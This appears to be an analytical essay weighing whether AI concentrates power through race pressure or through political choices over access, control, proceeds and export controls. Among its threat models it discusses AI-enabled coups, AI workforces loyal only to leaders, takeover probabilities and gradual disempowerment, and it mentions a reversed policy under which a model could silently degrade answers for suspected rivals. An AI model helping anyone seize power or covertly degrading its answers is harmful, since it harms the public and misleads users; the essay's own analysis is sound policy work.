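# Does AI concentrate power because of competition or because of political choices about distribution?

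## What the question means and how it could be tested

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may give a few companies, governments or individuals far more power than anyone holds today. People who expect this disagree about the cause. According to the competition thesis, rivalry forces firms and states to build AI capability, and this concentrates power whether or not they want it to. According to the distribution thesis, political decisions about who can use AI systems, who controls them and who receives the proceeds determine how concentrated AI-based power becomes.

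Both views appear in the 2026 debate. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, describe a company that sees the danger of moving too fast but concludes that it cannot slow down because a competitor will not. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, leans toward the political view. In an interview that Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands*, he worried that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI, and wanted social choices to steer it. If the competition thesis is right, rules on access and taxation are mostly wasted effort, and a government that fears concentration has to address the rivalry itself. If it is wrong, competition is a poor reason for not writing those rules.

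### Power and its concentration

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others, a definition they adapt from the sociologist Max Weber. On this definition, an actor with a more capable AI model does not always have more power. A firm with the best model may have little power over customers who can easily switch to a rival's, while a police ministry with a mediocre model may have a great deal of power over the people it watches.

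Power concentration is a shift of power to a few actors that leaves everyone else with little say. It comes in degrees, and power is already unevenly distributed. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. Stead and Hobbs call concentration extreme when AI lets an actor acquire power, the actor uses that power to disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A large share of the chip market is at most evidence that someone has acquired power, but arguments about concentration often go from such evidence to entrenchment without the steps in between.

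The opposite of concentration may be a balance of power rather than maximum decentralisation. Dean Ball, who leads a policy team at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *These Parchment Barriers* for a balance in which no small set of actors can dominate the rest. He opposes the most radical decentralisation because a world where any malicious individual can easily harm millions is not balanced either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise treats neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion as automatically safe.

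Power can concentrate at four levels:

- among firms, when one or a few developers pull away from their competitors and from the businesses that depend on them;
- among states, when one country gains an advantage that the others cannot answer;
- between a government and its citizens, when officials can watch, persuade or coerce people who have lost the means to resist;
- within one organisation, when a few executives or officials take control of systems that used to need the cooperation of many colleagues. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, discuss AI workforces loyal only to an institution's leaders, and small groups with exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

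Concentration can fall at one of these levels while rising at another. 80,000 Hours points out that stricter government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for government officials to do so. The routes to extreme concentration also tend to involve more than one level. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The estimate combines gut judgments with a simple model, so its size should not be given much weight. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government. A thesis about rivalry among firms could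 therefore be entirely correct without explaining most of what people fear.

### The AI terms in the dispute

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Cotra's *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026) described them as within a few months of one another.

Compute means the chips and data centres that developers need to train and run models. Few companies supply it. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold over two-thirds of global AI compute capacity. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the supply chain, measures concentration at every layer with the same index and finds that it is higher further upstream, towards the inputs to models.

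An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with enough compute can run and modify it. Almost all the major Chinese AI companies release their models this way, according to Wheatley. Such a release can widen access to models without changing who has access to the chips needed to run them.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and progress becomes much faster. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe years of advances arriving in months or less. They argue that existing checks on power between states, companies or branches of government work only as long as no actor is vastly more capable than the others. They also consider the whole prospect uncertain, and say the spread of capabilities could preserve those checks.

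### Two meanings of competition

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using "competition" to mean both market competition and race pressure. In market competition, several sellers contend for customers. Customers who dislike one seller's price or conditions can go to another, which limits what any seller can impose, so market competition tends to spread power. Race pressure is the incentive to move faster or take more risk because a rival may get there first. It can concentrate power because it favours whoever can pay for the next round of compute and gives governments a reason to combine scattered projects under one command.

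The same companies can face market competition and a race at once, cutting prices for their customers while they hurry towards a prize they expect only one of them to win. Naam (2026) writes about the market in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, where he says that several competing developers erode the possibility of monopoly, and that open-weight models erode it further. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* presents research on the race, in which each additional firm makes everyone devote a larger share of resources to speed and a smaller share to safety. They could both be right about the same industry, because Naam is talking about who holds power and the Chicago research is about the chance of a catastrophe.

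In practice, the two meanings conflict in competition law. Its goal, according to Hua and Belfield's *AI & Antitrust*, is to protect the process of competition between rival companies. But some of the cooperation that researchers propose would ease a harmful race. An agreement among developers to slow down, for example, would reduce race pressure, but an antitrust lawyer might see it as a cartel. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that AI companies fear this kind of scrutiny if they cooperate on safety.

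In what follows "rivalry" refers to race pressure, unless the market is named.

### One comparison, two predictions

Hardly anyone thinks that competition alone or policy alone explains why AI concentrates power. In *How to stop the AI apocalypse*, for example, the economist Kaushik Basu accepts parts of both explanations. He describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both held back. He also argues that a handful of very rich people might use AI to end democracy, so curbing extreme inequality is urgent. To separate the two explanations, one has to ask what would happen if competition changed and policy stayed the same, or the reverse.

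The competition thesis, read this way, is the claim that if policy changed and the rivalry remained, concentration would come out much the same. The distribution thesis is the claim that the same rivalry under different institutions would produce a different concentration. These are opposite predictions about one comparison. Write C for the degree of concentration, and consider the difference

C(strong rivalry, narrow distribution) − C(strong rivalry, wide distribution).

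The competition thesis puts this difference near zero, and the distribution thesis makes it large.

"Wide" and "narrow" have to describe rules rather than results, because if wide distribution meant that many people ended up with power, the distribution thesis would be true by definition. Wide rules might include several of the measures on 80,000 Hours' list: sharing the best capabilities broadly where this is safe, building data centres in more democracies, and writing contracts between developers and governments so that neither side gains too much influence. Taxes or public shareholdings could spread the proceeds. Under narrow rules, a few actors decide who uses the systems, answer to nobody for how they run them, and keep what they earn.

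| | Wide distribution | Narrow distribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong rivalry** | Competition thesis: high concentration, because only a few can keep up and the race wears the rules down. Distribution thesis: low concentration, because the rules spread what the race produces. | Both theses: high concentration. |
| **Weak rivalry** | Both theses: low concentration. | Competition thesis: low concentration, if rivalry is the only cause. Distribution thesis: high concentration, because a few hold systems that nobody else may use or check. |

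The world of 2026 looks closest to strong rivalry with narrow distribution, though open-weight models make distribution somewhat wider. Both theses predict high concentration under these conditions, so even steeply rising market shares do not favour one over the other.

The competition thesis has trouble explaining cases where rivalry is weak and distribution is narrow. A single developer with no rivals and no obligation to share seems unlikely to disperse power. A defender can reply that rivalry is sufficient for concentration but not necessary, and that monopolists concentrate power by some other route. That reply seems fair, but it leaves the thesis with no prediction for this case, so the test depends entirely on what happens when rivalry is strong and the rules require wide distribution.

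A more serious complication is that rivalry and rules influence each other. A supporter of the competition thesis may accept that wide rules would spread power if they lasted, but argue that they can't last because governments that fear falling behind will loosen them. In that case the top left cell stays empty or soon becomes empty. The other side can answer that rivalry is partly a product of policy, because law determines whether firms may agree to slow down and states decide whether to treat AI as a contest. Rules may also matter a great deal when rivalry is mild and very little when it is fierce, in which case each side has generalised from its own row or column.

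The table also leaves out the view in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) that people will lose influence as machines replace them throughout the economy and the state. This could happen in any of the four cells.

### What can stand in for the missing histories

We can observe only one cell at a time, because there is only one world. If it moved from narrow to wide rules next year, the models, the governments and the state of the rivalry would have changed as well, and nobody could tell which change had caused any difference in concentration. Waiting for the outcome wouldn't help either. Extreme concentration is by definition very hard to reverse, so the observation that settled the dispute would come too late to be useful. That leaves four kinds of indirect evidence, each with a weakness.

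Formal models can cover every combination of rivalry and rules, because their builders choose both. One example is the research behind the Chicago article, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Speed raises a firm's chance of arriving first, and safety lowers the chance of disaster. With few firms, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for them. Beyond a critical number of firms the expected value turns negative, but competitive pressure keeps them racing, because a disaster would hit them whether or not they took part and taking part at least offers a chance of winning. Institutions still matter while firms race, since consolidation, credible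 commitments to caution and a cautious public project can each improve the outcome in some circumstances. The model is of limited use for this question because it measures the risk of catastrophe, not the distribution of power. Its results also depend on the assumption that firms see enormous value in being first.

Experiments put people, or AI systems standing in for them, into a simplified race and vary one condition at a time, such as the number of rivals or the way the winner's prize is shared. Random assignment separates the effects of rivalry and rules, which normally change together. But the stakes are small, and the experimenter enforces the rules. Participants cannot lobby to repeal them, as real rivals would if the competition thesis is right.

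Comparisons between countries involve real stakes and real politics. Countries that face much the same technology and the same global race have different institutions, so researchers can check whether power ends up distributed differently within them. But these countries also differ in wealth, size and much else. And a country without a frontier developer cannot distribute control over systems that someone else owns, so these comparisons are probably more useful for studying power between governments and their citizens than power among states. Earlier technologies allow similar comparisons across time, but AI may not resemble them.

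The last kind of evidence is how actors behave under pressure. In early 2026 Anthropic held out on safety grounds in a dispute with the US Department of War, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) treats the episode as a sign that another company is likely to step in when one refuses. This fits the competition thesis well, because the refusal did not keep AI out of those networks. It also fits the distribution thesis, because a government was deciding on what terms it would accept a supplier and could have decided otherwise. Declarations are weaker evidence than conduct. An article in Lawfare quotes Anthropic's expectation that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but this promise requires nothing of the company until its rivals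 meet the condition. Stronger evidence would be cases in which an actor held back despite having much to lose, or in which a rule changed while the same rivals went on racing.

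## The case that competition forces actors to build AI capability

The competition thesis rests on an argument that someone could put to any firm or state that would rather AI came slowly, or not at all:

1. AI capability converts into military, economic and political power.
2. Some rival will develop it.
3. Whoever lacks it cannot defend itself against whoever has it.
4. So one must develop it.

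The first three lines are empirical, and evidence could overturn any of them. The fourth is a recommendation, which facts about rivals and weapons cannot justify alone. It also depends on an unstated value judgement, that being at a rival's mercy is worse than the risks of building AI. A government that expected advanced AI to destroy everyone could accept the first three lines and still refuse to build it, and so could a company that didn't much care which of its competitors won.

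People who say that a rival will develop AI may mean that holding back is futile, because the technology will arrive anyway, or that it is dangerous, because the rival will use the technology against those who lack it. For firms the argument is mostly about futility, since a developer that drops out loses its business but does not risk being attacked. Futility is the weaker reason to continue, because one developer's restraint still achieves something if it delays the technology by a year or leaves it to someone more careful.

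Even with the value judgement added, the argument does not show that competition concentrates power. If every actor could afford to follow the advice and did, many actors would have powerful AI. The competition thesis also requires that only a few can keep up. Whether that is true depends largely on who can get compute, and governments have considerable influence over that.

### Selection by war and trade

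In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe developed a theory that could support the argument that competition forces actors to build AI capability. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along its own path and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars mostly use the term as a criticism. Those who study particular inventions closely tend to find people making choices at every stage, and many conclude that society constructs its technology. Dafoe proposed that both camps can be right at different scales. He called his explanation for the determinist side "military-economic adaptationism".

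The theory works much like natural selection:

- Societies differ in their technologies and in the institutions that go with them, such as armies, tax systems and firms.
- Some of these combinations produce more military and economic strength than others.
- Societies compete, and those with weaker combinations lose wars, lose wealth, or copy the stronger ones to avoid losing.
- Over time the stronger combinations spread, whether or not anyone thought them an improvement.

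Competition can produce an outcome that nobody wants. A ruler who detests a new kind of army and refuses to raise one is defeated by rivals who have one. Because institutions spread along with the technologies they suit, competition can change how countries are governed as well as how they fight. If a government that rules through machines turned out to be stronger than one that has to persuade its citizens, the theory would predict that the first kind would spread, however few people preferred it.

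All of this holds across many societies and long periods. Within one country over a few years, selection has had little time to work, and a handful of people may decide which project gets the money. The theory can therefore predict that a technology with a large military or economic payoff will be used before long in a world of rival states, but not whether a particular company will release a particular model.

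The argument from competition still leaves room for choice. Competition constrains people tightly only where it is fierce and the options differ a lot in strength, so a society can pick the one it prefers of two about equally strong arrangements. Rivals can also act together to change what competition rewards, such as by agreeing to punish the use of some weapon. The theory also leaves open how soon competition takes effect. If powerful AI arrives within a few years, as its builders expect, most of the important decisions will be made in the short run, where the theory predicts least. But AI could also speed up competitive selection itself, leaving a state two years behind no time to copy the leader.

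The theory is also better at explaining what spreads than who ends up in charge. If every surviving state adopts a technology, the balance of power among them may change little.

### How Amodei and Anthropic make the case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a widely read American version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that superintelligence would provide a decisive military advantage and that China would compete for it. He wanted the United States to secure its laboratories against espionage, expected the government to end up running the project, and thought a comfortable lead would leave time for safety work.

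By 2026 the head of a frontier developer was making a similar case. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a 20,000-word essay on 26 January, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, reported. The essay describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a system that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields and works at many times human speed. If one country's military controlled such a thing and other countries had nothing like it, wrote Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, the contest would resemble a war between humans and mice. (Dafoe is among the people he thanks for comments on drafts.)

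Amodei calls the idea of stopping, or even substantially slowing, the technology "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe is simple, so if one company abstained, others would build it nearly as fast. If all the companies in democracies abstained, authoritarian governments would carry on, and he sees no way to convince them to stop when the prize is so large and nobody can enforce a ban. He regards this competition between states as beyond political control, but says that lawmakers could manage the race among companies inside democracies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, through a common legal framework of industry standards and regulation.

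Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, presents the argument as two scenarios. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese developers from training their own models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, the United States does neither, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. Beijing deploys them faster across its economy and army, and sells cheap data centres to much of the world. Anthropic strongly prefers the first scenario because it fears that, if the Chinese Communist Party led in AI, it would use the technology for repression on a scale that human enforcers could never manage.

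Anthropic offers some current evidence that capability converts into power. It reports that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. A regime that controls a model with a new military capability could deploy that capability within weeks. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, Beijing would have gained that ability first. In a later policy essay, Amodei put AI in the same class as nuclear weapons, which reshaped geopolitics, and the industrial revolution, which reshaped economic and social life.

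Greater AI capability may not convert into power so directly. The Dupuy Institute, which studies the history of warfare, expects people to keep offsetting more lethal weapons by changing how they fight, so that battles stay costly and indecisive. It argues that armies have absorbed new technology well only with suitable leadership and close coordination of economic, scientific and military resources. Anthropic also acknowledges that more than model quality matters. It lists adoption at home and distribution abroad as separate fronts of the competition, and warns that China could make up for weaker models by using them sooner and more widely. If so, a better model is one source of power among several, and some of the others are matters of policy.

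Anthropic's evidence also complicates the premise that some rival will develop AI regardless. Anthropic says that Chinese developers lack the domestic compute to compete, and that they keep up through smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and distillation. It cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much aggregate computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. How close China stays therefore depends partly on American enforcement. Amodei's position is consistent with this only because he separates the short run from the long run. He thinks that denying China chips can hold it back for a few years, after which it will build its own. This is roughly what Dafoe's theory would suggest, in that policy determines who is ahead this decade while competition ensures that somebody builds AI at all.

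In Anthropic's preferred future, a small number of AI labs lead at the frontier, and "All are based in the US." Anthropic presents this as the good outcome because the alternative is authoritarian leadership. But this world is still highly concentrated, and it comes about because policymakers chose it.

### Defence that needs AI of its own

The argument depends mostly on the claim that nobody can defend themselves without AI. If that claim is false, a cautious state could let others build AI and still protect itself. Amodei considers two ways it might do so.

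A defending country might rely on nuclear weapons to deter conquest, but Amodei doubts that this would hold. Powerful AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. An attacker might also take over a country gradually through surveillance and propaganda, so that a nuclear response never seems appropriate at any single moment. Or it might attack with a drone swarm, guessing that nobody would start a nuclear war in response. Amodei admits that these methods may prove infeasible, but he thinks the stakes are too high to count on that. His argument supports precaution and doesn't establish what AI can do.

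The other way is to develop countermeasures such as defensive drones, better cybersecurity and ways to protect people from propaganda. He replies that such defences "will only be possible with comparably powerful AI". An attacker whose AI designs better drones and finds more software flaws will overwhelm a defender who works by hand. He thinks attack and defence may be fairly balanced in cybersecurity, but he argues that this balance won't protect other countries if one country's AI is far stronger than theirs.

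This seems right but incomplete, because defence requires using a strong model, which is different from building one. In Anthropic's own best example, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as their monthly average for 2025. They did so with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic let them use, without training the model themselves. A country might likewise protect itself with an ally's AI if it could rely on the ally. The defensive argument is then partly about access, which is what the distribution thesis is about.

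Amodei and Anthropic both ask for a lead, although "comparably powerful" also describes parity. Amodei wants a lead because of the prospect of an intelligence explosion. Whoever is ahead may pull further ahead, so parity would not last, and he wants to be sure that no authoritarian country reaches that point first. Anthropic adds a safety argument that with Chinese developers close behind, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. A lead would relieve only part of that pressure, because several American companies would still be racing one another in Anthropic's good scenario, and none of the three policies it requests would slow that race.

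A strategist in Beijing could read the same four lines with the names exchanged and see an American lead of 12 to 24 months as the danger they describe. American efforts to gain that lead would then give China a reason to build faster, making the premise about rivals true. Amodei can answer that the two cases differ morally, since elected governments are less likely to use AI to enslave people. That may persuade a citizen of a democracy, but it gives Beijing no reason to stop. Anthropic expects talks on AI safety to go best when the United States has a large advantage. That may be right, but a state that believes it is defenceless without advanced AI has most reason to keep building when it is furthest behind.

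A balance of power between states does not protect the people inside them. Amodei, referring to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, acknowledges that several powers might each have strong AI and be unable to defeat one another, yet each could still repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI to defend itself with.

### What the authors would forbid democracies to do

An argument for arming democracies with AI can also justify arming their governments against their own citizens. Of the three texts, Amodei's essay covers this problem most fully. He argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He considers domestic mass surveillance and domestic mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. He thinks existing American law is inadequate, because the government could probably record every conversation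 in public places without violating the US constitution, and AI could now use those recordings to infer most citizens' loyalties. He would support new civil-liberties legislation, or even a constitutional amendment.

He is less strict about fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, because both have legitimate uses in defending a democracy. He wants safeguards for them, possibly with oversight from branches of government other than the executive. He mainly fears that a few people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He also suggests that AI companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, let individuals use large amounts of compute without accountability, or manipulate public opinion through their products.

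Anthropic's May paper sets no explicit limits on what democracies may do with AI. It predicts that American leadership would produce systems that protect civil liberties, but its three requests concern chips, distillation and exports. Aschenbrenner relied mainly on the existing chain of command and constitutional checks, and gave no comparable list of forbidden uses. The omission matters because a lead over China does not by itself stop a government or a company from misusing that lead at home. If Amodei is right that such limits are necessary and possible, he has accepted much of the distribution thesis.

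### Export controls as a hard case

American controls on AI chip sales are hard to assign to either thesis, because they are a political decision about who may have compute, but the government makes that decision for competitive reasons. The controls concentrate compute in fewer hands. They are also unusually good evidence, because they have changed several times while the United States and China kept competing.

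The main changes, drawn from Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* and ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), are these:

- In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. A year later it tightened the rules to catch chips that Nvidia and others had designed to fall just under the limits.
- In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world. In May, days before the rule took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.
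- In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200, a strong chip though not its best, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government.
- In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case.
- In November 2026 it restricted Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries.

The November rule closes a large gap. Selling a restricted chip to a Chinese company already required a licence, but a data centre in Malaysia could buy the chip freely and rent its computing power to the same company. The new rule requires a licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country on the US arms-embargo list (National Law Review,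 *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule counts linked data centres together and can apply to chips already installed. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for recipients with American headquarters or an American parent, provided the exporter reports the transaction. The rule is otherwise looser than the one it replaces. It formally repeals the Biden administration's worldwide licensing, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that this also removes a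 control on exporting the trained parameters of advanced models.

The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already serve Chinese clients above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or drop those clients. Congress may go further in December by passing a bill that requires chips to report their location. Nvidia has opposed the bill but has begun to tighten its own checks. Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia will require cloud companies outside the United States to use a tool that verifies where their chips are.

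The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that China gets 24% of its AI computing power through remote access and another 22% through smuggling, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Much of the capacity that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rented in South-East Asia may now go to American companies. James Chai, a researcher in Singapore, expects that only American firms have enough demand to replace the Chinese clients. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company whose major Chinese customer is ByteDance, wants American firms to make up at least 70% of its clients by mid-2027. The shift to American clients is still mostly a forecast and depends on enforcement, since some small operators may find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China.

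The competition thesis explains why these controls exist, but it explains their history less well. The United States faced the same rival throughout, yet between December 2025 and May 2026 it approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies, according to Reuters' account of licensing data that a House committee released. The number delivered may be lower. Both supporters and opponents of the sales appealed to competition. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, long argued that strict controls would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, and Trump backed him. Amodei compares the sales to arming North Korea with nuclear weapons and then boasting that an American company made the casings. If the same rivalry can justify both selling the chips and withholding them, rivalry alone did not decide who got them.

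A defender of the competition thesis can argue that governments under pressure may try wider distribution but soon retreat, since Washington closed the gap for remote access after only 18 months. This argument has some merit, although the retreat is incomplete, because Nvidia can still apply to sell H200s in China. The episode shows fairly clearly that policy can move compute from one country to another while a race continues. It is weaker evidence that policy can keep compute widely spread, because the longer-lasting American decisions have mostly limited its spread.

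### Speakers who gain from the race

Many of the people who describe the AI race as unavoidable are competing in it. Quartz read Amodei's essay as a "positioning statement" by a billionaire who asks society to restrain a technology that his company is racing to build. The Decoder reported that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with Palantir, a company that helps US immigration authorities track migrants. The policies Anthropic requested in its May paper would also benefit its business. Chip controls hold back Chinese competitors, action against distillation protects its models from cheap imitation, and export promotion opens foreign markets.

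Amodei anticipates some of this. He ranks AI companies among the actors most likely to misuse AI to seize power, after the Chinese government, democracies with advanced AI and undemocratic countries with large data centres, and admits that this is "somewhat awkward" for him to say. He wants closer scrutiny of companies like his own and would accept taxes aimed at them. He can answer the suspicion that regulation would shut out smaller rivals by pointing to two state transparency laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which exempt companies with annual revenue under $500 million. He also says that Anthropic has criticised government policy despite warnings that doing so would hurt the company, and that its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

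These replies have some merit, but not all of them answer the charge. Anthropic's value rose more than sixfold in the year it was criticising the government, so the criticism did not obviously hurt it financially. The pledge concerns money, and a founder can give away a fortune and still control the company. Amodei writes that those leading the AI boom should be willing to give up their power as well as their wealth, but he names no comparable pledge about power.

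A speaker's interest doesn't make a claim false, and speakers on both sides of this dispute have interests at stake. Huang, who argued against strict controls, had chips to sell. Such speakers' claims deserve less weight when nobody else can check them. Outsiders can check how many chips the government licensed, and prosecutors can test smuggling allegations in court. Similar checks aren't available for Amodei's claim that if one company holds back, others will build the technology nearly as fast, because it is a prediction about how frontier developers, including the one he runs, will behave.

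## The case that distribution and governance decide who holds power

The US government changed its rules on who could buy advanced chips several times while its rivalry with China continued. Supporters of the distribution thesis think governments can make similar choices about much else in AI. How much power a company gains from a strong model depends on whether the law lets the company keep it secret, whether the police may buy it, how heavily the government taxes the profits, and whether a judge can order the company to stop. Governments already decide these matters, so keeping the current rules is also a choice about who gets power.

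### Access, control, proceeds and legal checks

People who want to distribute AI power often have different things in mind:

- Access to models. A developer can release an open-weight model. The developer then can't cut off customers who run their own copies, charge them more or quietly change how the model behaves.
- Control over development. A company can give its board, or an outside body, the power to refuse a release. A chief executive who wants to misuse a system then needs other people's agreement.
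- The proceeds. A government can tax AI companies or capital gains and pay the money out as income, or put it in an investment account for every citizen. People who lose their wages still have something to live on, and the owners have less to spend on political influence.
- Legal power over those in charge. A court or agency can have the authority to inspect a system, block it or switch it off. This can limit abuse even if only a few organisations own such systems.

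A society can have one of these without the others. Matt Lane, a lawyer at the digital rights group Fight for the Future, supports open-source AI but thinks only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems Meta had designed, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. Citizens might live well on an AI dividend but be unable to stop a government that threatened to withdraw it. A country's courts might hold its only AI developer to strict rules while few people outside the company had access to its best models.

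### The direction of technology as a choice

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson made the broadest argument for this side in *Power and Progress* (2023). They reject the assumption that better technology sooner or later makes everyone richer, which they call the "productivity bandwagon". Employers have a reason to raise wages when an additional worker would add more to output, but output per worker can rise without that happening. If robots let two people in a warehouse ship the 1,000 parcels a day that used to take ten, output per worker rises from 100 parcels to 500, but hiring a third person would add almost nothing. If the owner instead buys a tool that lets each packer handle more parcels, and can sell the extra capacity, an additional packer becomes more valuable. Even then, workers would probably need some bargaining power to get a share of the gain.

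Acemoglu and Johnson argue that people choose which of these tools to develop, and that the choice usually reflects the interests and beliefs of whoever has money and persuasive power at the time. They want governments to tax labour and capital more evenly, subsidise technology that makes workers more useful, break up the largest technology companies and strengthen organised labour. They are wary of a universal basic income because it is based on the assumption that most people will have little to contribute. So they care more about who controls development than about how the proceeds are divided afterwards.

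How well this answers the competition thesis depends on how much strength a country or firm loses by choosing the tool that helps workers. If the two tools are about equally profitable, institutions can favour either one without putting firms or countries at a competitive disadvantage. But if replacing workers is much cheaper, a firm that keeps them loses business to one that doesn't, and a law against replacing them may drive the work abroad. Acemoglu and Johnson's examples show that societies have had such choices before, but not that advanced AI will leave a similar choice open.

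In early 2024, Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, wrote in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* that a few firms control the cloud infrastructure, data and labour that large-scale AI needs. She argues that these firms have also influenced AI research for over a decade, including what counts as leading work. In her account, they pushed the field towards ever larger models, which increased demand for resources that only they could supply. If she is right, the competition thesis gets the causes partly backwards, because concentrated power helped to create a race that only the largest firms could run. She concludes that there is "nothing inevitable" about where the technology goes.

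This history seems plausible, but it doesn't establish that a different path would have worked as well. Developers outside the American technology industry have also built very large models. Beijing-based Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). Alibaba backs Moonshot, which fits Myers West's point about who can pay. But the example also suggests that size brings real advantages, whatever first led companies to pursue it.

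Competition policy offers one way to act on the AI Now analysis. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, identifies four chokepoints where large companies can hold back smaller ones: computing resources, data, access to models and the channels through which products reach customers. He wants the US government to increase competition among providers of computing power, help smaller developers compete and keep distribution channels open. As an example of a rule that opened up a monopolist's technology, he cites a 1956 antitrust settlement that made AT&T license its more than 7,800 patents without royalties. These policies would strengthen market competition, and someone who holds the distribution thesis can support them.

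Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, is more worried about who may do research. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he says he thinks centralising access to advanced AI leads to a "permissioned frontier", where researchers need the consent of a few private companies to work on the most capable systems. He accepts that centralising access can seem reasonable because advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons. His example of the danger is an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade a model's answers when users appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thinks the real problem was that the company had assumed the decision was its own to make.

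Konwinski points out that the internet could have become a closed system run by telecommunications and computing companies, and he credits its openness to decisions by particular people, such as the engineers who designed its protocols. He wants a research commons to help keep AI open in a similar way, with frontier-scale compute, state-of-the-art models and money from governments and philanthropists. Academics could then study the most capable systems without joining a company. He admits that even a well-funded commons would not match the budgets of the largest laboratories. It would therefore spread knowledge and skills more than control of the strongest models. He also stands to gain, since Databricks and Perplexity both benefit when other companies' models are cheap and easy to use.

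### Executives who warn against concentration

In the summer of 2026 several technology companies argued for wide access to AI. The release of Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the best American models, led some US officials to call for restrictions on Chinese models. On 24 July a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter against restricting open-weight models. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising the letter and notes that OpenAI signed late and Anthropic did not sign.

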